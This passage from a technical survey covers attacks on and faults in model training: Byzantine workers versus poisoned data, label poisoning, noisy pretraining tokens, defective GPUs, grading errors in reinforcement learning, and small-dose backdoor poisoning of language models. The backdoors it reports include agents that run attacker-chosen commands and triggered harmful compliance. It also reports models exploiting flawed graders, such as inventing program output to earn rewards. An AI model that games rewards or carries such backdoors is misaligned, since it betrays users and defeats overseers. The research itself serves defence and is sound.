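Byzantine workers can do more. For b ≥ n/3, Boudou and colleagues proved that the factor b/(n − b) becomes at least of order

√(b/(n − 2b)).

Suppose 40 of 100 workers are corrupted, and 30 of the honest workers report 1 while the other 30 report −1. If all the corrupted workers send 2.06, the 60 reports that agree best are theirs and 20 of the honest reports of 1, which together average 1.71. Poisoned data could not produce this output, because the average of gradients no longer than 1 can't exceed 1. The corrupted workers can also react to a small change in the honest reports, which a poisoner can't do. If one honest example is different, they send an enormous number instead. The rule then discards their reports and averages the honest ones, so changing one example moves every step from 1.71 to about 0.

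The table compares the orders of the two terms for 100 workers, without constants.

| Bad workers | Poisoned data | Byzantine workers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | between 0.13 and 0.33 |
| 34 | 0.52 | at least 1.03 |
| 40 | 0.67 | at least 1.41 |
| 45 | 0.82 | at least 2.12 |
| 49 | 0.96 | at least 4.95 |

The first row contains a range because the theory is incomplete when fewer than a third of the workers are bad. The upper bound for Byzantine workers is of order √(b/(n − b)), but the best lower bound is of order b/(n − 2b), which is a constant factor above the value for poisoning. Below a third, any selection that includes all the Byzantine workers must also include honest workers from both camps, so the Byzantine workers have to send less extreme gradients. Boudou and colleagues conjecture that the lower bound is the true value for training with exact gradients. If so, the gap between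 Byzantine workers and poisoning would be at most a constant factor in the cases that matter most, since few operators would run a system in which a third of the machines are hostile.

In a simulation with 15 workers, the Byzantine attack produced a larger generalisation error than the worst poisoning for every number of bad workers from 1 to 7. The simulation used the same artificial linear loss as the proofs, so it doesn't show how large the gap would be for a real model.

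Stability in general gives only an upper limit on the generalisation error. To show that the gap between Byzantine attacks and poisoning also exists in the generalisation error itself, Boudou and colleagues constructed a data distribution for which this error is exactly proportional to stability. On this distribution, with b of the n workers corrupted, the error under Byzantine attack is larger than under any poisoning by a factor of order (n − b)/√(b(n − 2b)). This factor is 2 when a third of the workers are corrupted, and it grows without limit as the corrupted fraction approaches one half and the number of workers increases. The lower bounds apply to only one aggregation rule and to worst-case data, and the main theorems don't cover momentum.

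The result is compatible with the one from 2024. The training loss depends on how accurately the server estimates the direction of each step, and both kinds of attacker can worsen that estimate about equally. Stability depends on how far two almost identical runs drift apart. A poisoned example gives similar gradients at similar values of w, which limits the drift, but Byzantine reports need not be similar at similar values of w.

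This gives operators a reason to verify computations. A worker can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its gradients follow from a data set it committed to at the start, without revealing the data. Such proofs limit a Byzantine attacker to poisoning its data. They would also prevent the attack of Bouaziz and colleagues, which needs new images at every step. They can't detect poison that was in the data set from the start.

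### When the plain average is the better defence

A robust aggregation rule can do more harm than the attackers if they are weak enough. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, studied workers with false labels but genuine inputs, such as an employee who marks spam as legitimate email.

False labels alone have a limited effect on the gradient. In softmax regression, the extension of logistic regression to several classes, the gradient of an example is at most twice as long as its input, whatever the label. Let A be the largest possible distance between a poisoned worker's gradient and the honest average, and let H_max be the largest such distance for an honest worker. If a share α of the workers have false labels, the floors for the squared gradient are of order

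plain average: α²A²

trimmed mean: α²H_max²/(1 − 2α)².

When it is unknown which workers are poisoned, no method can have a floor below the order of α² × min(A², H_max²). If honest workers differ from each other about as much as the poisoned ones differ from them, A and H_max are of the same order, and the plain average is the best possible up to a constant. This happens in softmax regression when every worker has examples of only one class. The squared distances are multiplied by 0.01 for the plain average and 0.016 for the trimmed mean when 10% of workers are poisoned, and by 0.16 and 4 when 40% are.

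The softmax regression formula also explains how a robust rule fails here. Suppose ten workers each hold examples of a different digit. For the parameters that score the digit 7, only the worker with the sevens sends a gradient that raises the score, while the others send gradients that lower it. A trimmed mean that discards the smallest and largest value of every entry therefore removes the only values from which the model could learn to recognise a 7.

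Peng and colleagues tested this with ten workers, one of which had poisoned labels. They changed each of its labels y to either 9 − y or the label with the lowest probability under the current model. They trained softmax regression and a small network on handwritten digits, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. When each worker had data from a single class, the plain average was the most accurate in every case, though still less accurate than training without an attack. The trimmed mean failed completely on both networks.

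When all workers had the same mix of classes, the ranking reversed for softmax regression, and the plain average was clearly the worst. This agrees with Yin and colleagues' earlier experiment on relabelled digits.

The advantage of the plain average disappears if attackers can also choose their inputs. An input a thousand times longer than normal can produce a gradient a thousand times longer unless the program checks for such inputs. For neural networks, Peng and colleagues measured A during training but did not prove a limit on it.

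### How realistic are arbitrary gradients?

Critics of the Byzantine model argue that real attackers have little information and little control. As Farhadkhani and colleagues present the argument before answering it, each worker sees only a small part of the system and so can't be omniscient. Peng and colleagues cite a 2022 study of production federated learning by Virat Shejwalkar and colleagues, which found that plain averaging was robust when fewer than 0.1% of workers were poisoned.

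Much of this disagreement is about the share of bad participants. Bouaziz and colleagues consider 0.1% too optimistic for data from the internet, and cite estimates that 5% to 15% of Twitter accounts were bots. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that Facebook removed around six billion fake accounts in 2019. These figures show that fake accounts are easy to create, but not how much of any training set they produced or whether their owners wanted to damage a model.

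The theory gives the critics limited support. An omniscient attacker who sends arbitrary gradients can increase the training loss no more than one who poisons data, up to constants and an unresolved factor of L/μ, so a defence designed for arbitrary gradients is also useful against poisoned data. The same holds for stability when fewer than a third of workers are corrupted, if the conjecture of Boudou and colleagues is right. The critics have a better case when attackers can change only labels and honest workers have very different data, because a robust rule then discards useful gradients to guard against attacks that these attackers can't carry out.

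They also have a good case for a neural network trained in one data centre on data collected beforehand. An outsider can't see w or send vectors in that setting, and no experiment described here has reduced such a network's accuracy to chance with a small, fixed set of poisoned examples. But all these comparisons measure overall loss or accuracy, and an attacker who wants a backdoor doesn't need to reduce either.

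## Random faults in the training of large models

Most of the corruption in real training runs is unintended and comes from wrong labels, junk text, defective chips and unreliable grading. These faults are random in the everyday sense, but the classical theorems cover them only if the errors they cause in the gradient also average to zero.

Neural networks of the 2010s learned surprisingly well from randomly wrong labels, as *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick et al., 2017) reported. The errors that such labels cause in the gradient do not average to zero. Suppose an annotator replaces 90% of the labels in a ten-class task with classes drawn uniformly at random. An example then has its right label with probability 19% and each wrong label with probability 9%. The average gradient pushes the network towards these probabilities, so it becomes much less confident but still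 ranks the right class first. If the annotator instead labelled 60% of cats as dogs, the network would rank "dog" first for pictures of cats, although far fewer labels would be wrong.

Most of this early research used small networks and data sets, as Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*. They found in their own experiments that larger language models can be much less tolerant of noisy data.

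### Random tokens in pretraining data

Web text contains some effectively random sequences, such as hash codes. Zhang and colleagues imitated them by adding random tokens to clean text, and trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters on the result. They drew each noise token uniformly from a fixed list. In some runs, they overwrote each clean token with a noise token with probability α. In others, they inserted noise tokens at random positions until these made up a share α of the text. With insertion at α = 55%, a document of 1,000 tokens gained about 1,220 noise tokens.

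Each setting was run with 20 random seeds. A run counted as divergent if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. No run on clean data diverged, but many runs on noisy data did. When the noise consisted of inserted tokens drawn from a list of five, a model with 540 million parameters never diverged at α = 30% and always diverged at α = 70%.

Larger models diverged more often, mainly because they were deeper. Adding layers made training much less stable, but widening them had little effect. A model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15% of runs when only 5% of the tokens were noise. Whether a run diverged also depended heavily on chance. Four runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with 15% noise differed only in their random seed, and two of them diverged.

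Inserting noise tokens was worse than overwriting existing ones, and drawing the noise from a list of five tokens was worse than drawing it from the full vocabulary of 200,000, although it hardly mattered which five were used. An earlier study by Jinghan Ru and colleagues drew its noise from the full vocabulary, which helps explain why it reported only slightly higher losses and no divergence.

Random tokens break the assumption that the error has mean zero. Every noise token produces a gradient that makes the model more likely to predict that token. If 55% of the text is noise drawn evenly from five tokens, the average gradient pushes the model towards giving each of them a probability of about 11%, whatever the context. Averaging cannot remove this bias relative to clean text, which explains why even the stable runs ended with a higher loss on clean tokens.

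The bias does not explain the divergence, because the gradients are unbiased when measured against the noisy text, and SGD on a smooth loss should not diverge if the learning rate is low enough. The noise may instead have moved training into regions where a learning rate that was safe on clean data was too high. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this in the attention scores, which determine how much each token influences the others. Divergence occurred only in settings where the largest score had passed about 1,800 by step 1,000. Normalising the vectors used to compute these scores prevented every divergence in the 540-million-parameter model, even with 70% noise. However, runs on clean data that diverged because the learning rate was too high had much larger scores, above about 4,000, so the two kinds of divergence are not identical.

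These runs were short, at about five billion tokens each, and most used far more noise than a carefully filtered data set is likely to contain. The result for the 35-layer model is the most worrying for practice. All the runs used gradient clipping, which did not prevent the divergence.

### Defective chips

Silent data corruption seems closer to random noise, because a faulty chip's errors don't systematically favor any token. It is common enough to matter in large training runs. According to Ma and colleagues, Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent data corruption, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini.

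The errors of a defective chip usually don't have mean zero either. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective graphics processors (GPUs) from the training clusters of ByteDance, a Chinese technology company. The errors depended strongly on the input. One GPU multiplied matrices wrongly only when the numbers were in certain ranges, and another got every result wrong in one number format. When the researchers reran the calculations that had exposed a fault, some GPUs failed every time and others about once in a hundred million attempts.

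Such errors often do little damage because they are small compared with the true gradient. If an adversary could cause a 5% error, the largest that Ma and colleagues found, at every step, training would need only 0.3% more steps under the earlier bound for relative errors.

Ma and colleagues measured these errors by copying the parameters from a healthy machine to a faulty one after every step. When they stopped copying, the two machines' loss curves stayed almost identical, but their parameters drifted apart. The drift was similarly fast on most of the faulty machines, although the share of wrong values in intermediate results ranged from less than one in a trillion to about 3%. The speed of drift therefore seems to depend more on the shape of the loss than on the amount of corruption. Convergence theory for losses with many minima allows the parameters to drift apart, since it guarantees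 a small gradient but not convergence to a particular minimum.

The drift was usually harmless. After fine-tuning on reading-comprehension questions, models from most of the affected machines disagreed with the healthy model on about 5% of the answers. Changing the order of the training data caused slightly more disagreement, 6.7%. But on three machines the loss jumped during this fine-tuning. Two of the runs recovered. On the third machine the jump came near the end, and the finished model got every question wrong.

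In a follow-up study, *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025) trained the same language model on twelve faulty machines with different learning rates. Their results suggest that faults do more harm when training is already close to instability.

| Learning rate | Loss on a healthy machine | Worst result on a faulty machine | Machines with a loss more than 0.5% higher |
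|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 2.675 | 0.17% higher | 0 |
| 0.001 | 2.635 | 0.32% higher | 0 |
| 0.005 | 2.613 | Diverged | 5 |
| 0.005, from a healthy checkpoint | 2.607 | 0.05% higher | 0 |

The highest learning rate gave the best result on healthy hardware but was the least tolerant of faults. In the last row, the faulty machines took over only after 2,000 steps, when learning-rate warmup had ended, and they did almost no damage. A larger model was also more fragile on one machine, where the computation eventually produced NaN values and skipping the affected steps did not save the run.

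### Which bits matter

Real defects are hard to control, so Altenbernd and colleagues simulated them by flipping chosen bits in the inputs of matrix multiplications while training language models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters on a single GPU.

The models stored numbers in a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits. Flipping a digit bit changes a number by at most half its size. Flips in these bits or the sign bit had no noticeable effect on the loss. The exponent sets the number's scale, so flipping its fourth-lowest bit multiplies or divides the number by 256, and flipping the next one does so by 65,536. Flips in these two bits raised the loss, and flips in the three bits above them produced invalid numbers.

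Faults in the forward pass rarely had lasting effects, but faults in the backward pass, which computes the gradients, raised the gradient's length from about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹, or to infinity. Clipping limited most of the damage. Without it, one corrupted gradient could make Adam's running average of gradient sizes infinite. Because Adam divides each step by this average, the affected parameters would then stop changing permanently.

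The damage also depended on how often the faults occurred. For one fault in the smallest model, the loss after 1,000 steps was as follows.

| Steps with a fault | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

Training recovers from an isolated fault if enough fault-free steps follow, but in longer runs each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps on average.

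Altenbernd and colleagues avoided this loss with a simple check that repeats a training step if the size of the parameter update changes abruptly, especially if the gradient also jumps. This took about 1% more time and brought the final loss back to its fault-free value in all three model sizes. The test favoured the method because the researchers switched the fault off during the repeated step, whereas a real defect might strike again. The check is designed to detect large disturbances, so it can miss small errors that recur.

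### Finding the faulty GPU

Small recurring errors are common in production. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs during 35 million GPU-hours of monitored training at ByteDance, or about one incident every eight days for a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, and the others would probably have gone unnoticed. Every fault detected recurred on the same device, so none was a one-off event such as a cosmic ray strike.

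Their system, AEGIS, first runs a quick test on selected calculations. For example, it compares a checksum of a matrix product with the value expected from the inputs, or compares two results that training computes twice anyway. If the test suggests an error, AEGIS checks it with an exact comparison, repeating the calculation if necessary while the GPU would otherwise be idle. In production this slowed training by 0.86%. As engineers removed the faulty GPUs, incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to 5 in the second. Other checks found one more faulty GPU, whose errors occurred in a part of the model that AEGIS did not cover.

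Testing GPUs before training is much less effective, partly because many faults develop later. In Zheng and colleagues' data, only a quarter of faults appeared before deployment, while 40% appeared after about a year of use. Meta (2025) therefore repeats its dedicated hardware tests across its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days and runs very short tests alongside normal work. But a generic test can still miss a fault because it may never use the numbers that trigger it.

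Zheng and colleagues instead replay the training run. When something suspicious happens, their system, SDCHunter, divides the cluster into two halves, gives both the same data and compares the results bit by bit. This works only if healthy GPUs always produce identical results, so the training software must even add numbers in the same order every time. The first stage takes less than an hour and slows training by less than 4% while it runs. The training job can then resume on other machines while engineers look for the defective GPU.

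| Method | Defective GPUs found |
|---|---|
| Standard stress test | 20% |
| Watching the loss and gradient size | 25% |
| Hardware diagnostic tools | 30% |
| Replay with SDCHunter | 100% |

The 100% refers to GPUs already known to be defective, so it excludes unnoticed faults. The system found 91% of the artificial faults that the researchers injected. SDCHunter also starts only after a warning sign, such as a jump in the loss, but most of the incidents AEGIS found had produced no visible failure.

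### Random errors in rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program often gives a language model a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The program can make mistakes, such as rejecting "0.5" when the stored answer is "1/2".

Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives the answer y, and let r(y) be the correct reward. The policy gradient, which raises the expected reward, is

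g = E[r(y)∇log π(y)].

Now suppose that the program flips each reward with probability ρ, independently of the answer. A correct reward of 1 becomes 1 − ρ on average, and a correct reward of 0 becomes ρ. Both cases fit the formula

average observed reward = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)r(y).

The constant ρ has no effect on the expected gradient, because E[∇log π(y)] is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1. What remains is

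expected gradient = **(1 − 2ρ)g**.

Random flips therefore shorten the expected gradient but keep its direction if ρ is below 50%. In the terms used earlier, the bias is −2ρg, a relative error with r = 2ρ, and convergence requires r < 1. At ρ = 50% the model learns nothing, and above that it learns to give wrong answers. If the program accepts wrong answers at a rate ρ⁺ and rejects right ones at a rate ρ⁻, the factor 1 − 2ρ becomes 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, according to *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi's (2026) review of 58 studies.

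At ρ = 40% the expected gradient is a fifth as long as without flips. The noise in the gradient does not shrink with it, so reaching the same relative accuracy takes about 25 times as many answers. Even so, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) found in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* that models can learn from such rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that the score of one model with seven billion parameters rose from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test with 40% flips, compared with 76% without any. With 50% flips it did not learn, as the formula predicts. But a different model collapsed at 30%, where the formula predicts only slower learning.

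Part of this gap between theory and practice comes from the training algorithm, which often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Random flips shrink the reward signal but not the penalty, so flipping 40% of rewards has the same effect on the expected update as making the penalty five times as strong. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that the final model is then worse, however long training runs. The paper also estimates the two error rates and corrects for them, which raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming.

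GRPO compares the rewards for several answers to the same question and divides the differences by the rewards' spread. If all eight answers in a group are right, there should be nothing to learn from them, but a single flipped reward creates a difference, which the division makes large. This may be why, in an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered performance by 3 to 5 points, while flipping all the rewards in up to 15% of groups lowered it by less than 2.

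### Systematic errors in rewards

If the grading error depends on the answer, the average observed reward is r(y) + b(y), and the expected gradient is

g + E[b(y)∇log π(y)].

The second term pushes the model towards answers that the program wrongly favours. It can point in any direction and may not shrink as the model improves.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) compared random and systematic errors directly. They trained two language models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, to add and subtract decimal numbers. The correct answers were known, so they could plant specific errors in an otherwise perfect grading program. The percentages in the table come from Gupta and Joshi, who give the accuracy with perfect grading as 86%.

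| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Randomly rejects right answers or accepts wrong ones | Slower learning, mostly similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls at 64% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses to 0.6% |

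Rejecting one format did little harm because the model could switch to another and still be right. The two keywords had such different effects because they came with different behaviour. Answers beginning with "Certainly" still contained proper arithmetic, but with "python" the model learned to write what looked like a computer program and make up its output.

The error rate at the start of training did not predict these results. A keyword can be rare at first, but every reward for it makes it more common. In the third row of the table, the program accepted nearly all wrong answers after about 50 steps, because most of them had become close enough to pass. When a keyword earned a false reward only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

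Ordinary grading programs can fail in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which a language model judged the answers, and 94% of them eventually consisted of the words "Thought Process:". Some systematic errors do less harm. In another experiment, incomplete software tests accepted some wrong programs and raised the training reward by 8 points, but accuracy on new problems was within 0.2 points of that in a run with stricter tests.

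Accidental errors can be harmless even when their mean is not zero. With randomly flipped rewards, the right answer still earns the highest average reward, and with evenly spread wrong labels, it is still the most common label. Most chip faults are small compared with the gradient. The dangerous errors are rare enormous values, faults in a run that is already close to instability, and errors that training makes more frequent. A grading error of the last kind can do as much damage as an adaptive adversary, because reinforcement learning finds and reinforces whatever earns a reward.

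## Small numbers of poisoned documents and the limits of convergence theorems

Convergence theorems for SGD bound the average loss or, for neural networks, only the size of the gradient. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a backdoor's trigger, so training can converge as the theorems guarantee and still produce a model with a backdoor.

### What a low average loss allows

Suppose that a model's average loss on clean data is within ε of the lowest possible. The model could match the best one on nearly all inputs and have a loss that is higher by M on the rest. If the rest have a total probability of p, they add pM to the average, so the bound allows any p up to

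ε/M.

With ε = 0.001 and M = 10, that is one input in 10,000. A loss of 10 means that a language model gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so it can be entirely wrong on those inputs.

Longer training does not close this gap in practice. If a trigger appears in one clean input in a billion, a wrong response to it adds at most 10⁻⁸ to the average loss. If DG = 1, the classical bound DG/√T falls below that value only after 10¹⁶ steps. If the trigger never appears in clean data, the model can respond to it in any way and still have a perfect average loss. A few hundred poisoned examples are also well within the limit of about √T corrupted steps in a long run.

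A small share of poison barely raises the average loss on clean data. Suppose each clean example has the loss w²/2 and each poisoned example has the loss (w − 1)²/2, with poisoned examples making up a share s of the data. Training on the mixture leads to w = s, where the clean loss is s²/2, or 0.00005 with 1% poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, proved that the excess loss generally grows with the square of the poison share when the losses are smooth enough and the clean optimum is well defined.

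Their own language models did not follow this rule. Performance on clean text worsened roughly as a fractional power of the poison share, and the exponent changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues propose that heavy-tailed data is the cause, but this remains a hypothesis for language models. They measured overall quality, not backdoors, and used larger poison shares than most backdoor studies.

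### A trigger that clean examples never contain

According to Seddik and Seddik's *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026), Tianyu Gu and colleagues introduced backdoor attacks in 2017. In one of Gu's examples, a road-sign classifier mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a small sticker on it. In 2021, Jonas Geiping and colleagues published gradient matching, an attack that needs no trigger. The attacker slightly alters some training images, leaving their labels correct, so that their gradients point in nearly the same direction as the gradient that would train the model to make a chosen mistake, such as misclassifying one particular photograph. Bouaziz and colleagues used a similar idea to make their poisoned images, but they aimed to ruin the whole model.

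A simple spam filter shows why a rare trigger can need so few examples. Suppose the filter is a logistic classifier with one weight for each word. The gradient for a word's weight is zero on every email that does not contain the word. An ordinary spam email has a score of −3, so the filter gives it a 5% probability of being legitimate. An attacker adds spam emails that contain a rare word and are labeled "legitimate". If the learning rate is 0.5 and the other weights stay fixed, eight such emails raise the score above zero, and the filter then lets through spam with that word.

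The clean emails don't change the rare word's weight, so it doesn't matter whether a thousand or a billion of them arrive between the eight poisoned ones. This assumes one email per step, a constant learning rate and no penalty on large weights. In a neural network, a rare word shares most of its parameters with common words, so training on clean emails can weaken the association even if none of them contains the word.

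### One poisoned example in a linear model

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that a single poisoned example can be enough, even if the attacker has seen none of the clean data. Their simplest theorem concerns a linear classifier f that gives an input x the score ⟨f, x⟩. Its labels y are +1 or −1, and training minimises

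‖f‖²/2 + C × Σ max(0, 1 − y⟨f, x⟩).

The constant C sets the weight of the examples relative to the penalty on large f. Suppose there are n clean inputs, each of length at most R, and the cosine of the angle between any of them and the poisoned input is at most τ in size. The poisoned example gets the attacker's label if its length r satisfies

r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)).

If the poisoned input is perpendicular to all the clean ones, τ is zero and the condition becomes r > 1/√C. This condition doesn't depend on the amount of clean data, because no clean example counteracts the poisoned one. In this case, the classifier also classifies clean inputs exactly as it would have without the poison.

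If τ is not zero, every clean example may slightly counteract the poison, and the required length grows with n. With 10,000 clean inputs of length 1, τ = 0.01 and C = 1, the poisoned input must be about 100 times as long as any clean one. A simple check on input length would detect it, and Peinemann and colleagues explicitly leave detection out of their analysis. On seven standard data sets, however, poisons much shorter than the theorem requires worked every time, with no visible loss of accuracy on clean inputs. Peinemann and colleagues also extend the theorem to ReLU neural networks, under further assumptions about what the attacker knows.

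### 250 documents at every model size

An attacker who writes text cannot scale up an input in this way, so the number of documents matters more. Earlier studies of language models usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text. For a large model, even 0.1% is an enormous amount of text.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested this assumption in the largest pretraining experiment on poisoning up to that time. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of computation, and the two smaller sizes also on half and twice as much text, so the data sets ranged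 from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and ran each setting with three random seeds.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. To detect it, the researchers measured perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. When perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger, the output was already visibly damaged.

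The backdoor did not work reliably at any model size with 100 poisoned documents, but it worked at every size with 250, although these made up a much smaller share of the larger models' training text.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
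| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The effect was similar but not identical across model sizes. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 500 in the others. With 500, the final increases were closer together. Models generally began producing gibberish after training on 100 to 250 poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text lay between them.

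Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for a different behaviour, switching from English to German. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. However, when each mini-batch with poison contained many poisoned examples, the attack needed more of them in total. The researchers suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, and packing the examples together leaves fewer such steps.

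### Fine-tuning and later clean training

Far fewer poisoned examples were enough in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German using data sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, and in each case between 50 and 90 poisoned examples brought the success rate above 80%. They also fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger, and again a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. In the formulas they fitted to these results, the number of poisoned examples needed grows very slowly, like log log n with the size n of the data set, though they warn that other formulas could fit as well.

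The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of clean data. Lowering the learning rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The spam filter behaves similarly, because each poisoned email moves the rare word's weight less when the learning rate is lower.

The timing of the poisoned examples also mattered. When they all came at the start of fine-tuning, later clean training gradually removed the backdoor. Training directly against the unwanted behaviour weakened the backdoor faster. Fine-tuning the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on about 100 German questions with English answers reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, 2,000 such examples brought it close to zero.

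These results do not show whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the full training of a commercial model. Anthropic chose gibberish, which it describes as a low-stakes behaviour, because researchers can measure it without further fine-tuning. It is unclear whether the same number of poisoned documents would be enough for larger models or for behaviours such as writing insecure code, which earlier work had found harder to install. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. Anthropic also points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen text into the training data, not writing enough of it.

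### Harder behaviours in 2026

Later experiments support the importance of the absolute number of poisoned examples, but that number can be much larger than 250. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model to carry out an unauthorised action when a request contained a trigger. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately in 161 runs, and counted a run as successful if the backdoor worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned. Success became common at about 1,000. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of whether the required number is constant than the pretraining study.

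The training loss did not predict how well the backdoor worked. In one setting, four runs with different random seeds ended with losses within 0.007 of each other, but the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

Clean data helped to hide the backdoor. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successfully poisoned models misbehaved on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

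*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a backdoor from pretraining can survive later training on clean data. The researchers pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned each into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. The backdoor made the agent run a command the attacker chose. One trigger was an ordinary kind of file path that a user's request might contain, and the other was a rare string of symbols. The table gives the share of prompts on which the attack worked at least once in 32 attempts.

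| Parameters | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

On prompts without a trigger, the agents ran the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. They scored about the same as clean models on ordinary tests, so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

The number of documents mattered greatly. At 0.1%, the poison amounted to about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, ten times as many as in the gibberish experiment, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts in the largest model, compared with 20% for the full amount in a comparable run. Each of these lower-dose results comes from a single run. They show that 250 documents is not a general threshold for dangerous behaviour, but they don't refute the finding that the number needed is nearly constant, because Hu and colleagues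 did not vary the amount of clean text.

Whether larger models are more vulnerable is also unsettled. Each model in this study was trained on the same poison, and the largest retained the most of its effect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for a different kind of poison, which needed no trigger and made models favour one named entity over another. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%.

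### Why might the number stay nearly constant?

The experiments establish the pattern over a certain range of models, but they don't establish its cause. One possible mechanism, illustrated by the spam filter, is that clean data without the trigger neither strengthens nor weakens the response to it. Souly and colleagues mention another possibility, which is that larger models learn more from each example, and this may offset any dilution by the extra clean text.

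Seddik and Seddik analyse a model with a single neuron and ask how strong a trigger must be if a share π of one class is poisoned. For a linear model, the required strength grows like π^(−1/2). If the neuron can also learn to respond to the square of a feature, it grows only like π^(−1/4), so cutting the share of poison a hundredfold requires a trigger about three times as strong instead of ten times. In both cases, the effect on clean accuracy is at most of order π², which is very small when π is small. Results on simulated data fitted to three image data sets matched these predictions.

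Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism for the near-constant number of poisoned documents in language models, but it explains only part of the effect. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, the share of poisoned text fell about 22-fold from the smallest model to the largest. The formula for the more flexible neuron would therefore require a trigger about twice as strong, but the same trigger worked at every model size. The difference may arise because clean inputs in the theory vary along the trigger's direction and so directly counteract it, while clean text that never contains the trigger phrase does not.

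### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can make poisoning effective, whereas in the results discussed so far it has at worst failed to dilute the poison.

In their main experiment, they told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had shown that such data can pass on a teacher's habits to a student model that starts from the same parameters. A student trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A student trained on the combined data answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise.

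The extra training steps do not explain the change. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and training on 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4% German. When the researchers kept the total at 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest with 30% poison and disappeared at 0% and 100%.

Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings. The table gives the share of responses that showed the unwanted behaviour when the trigger was present.

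| Poisoned examples | Behaviour | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists, Qwen3-8B | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Number lists, Gemma-3-4b | Answers in German | 0% | 98.7% |
| Obsolete bird names, Qwen3-8B | Writes like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
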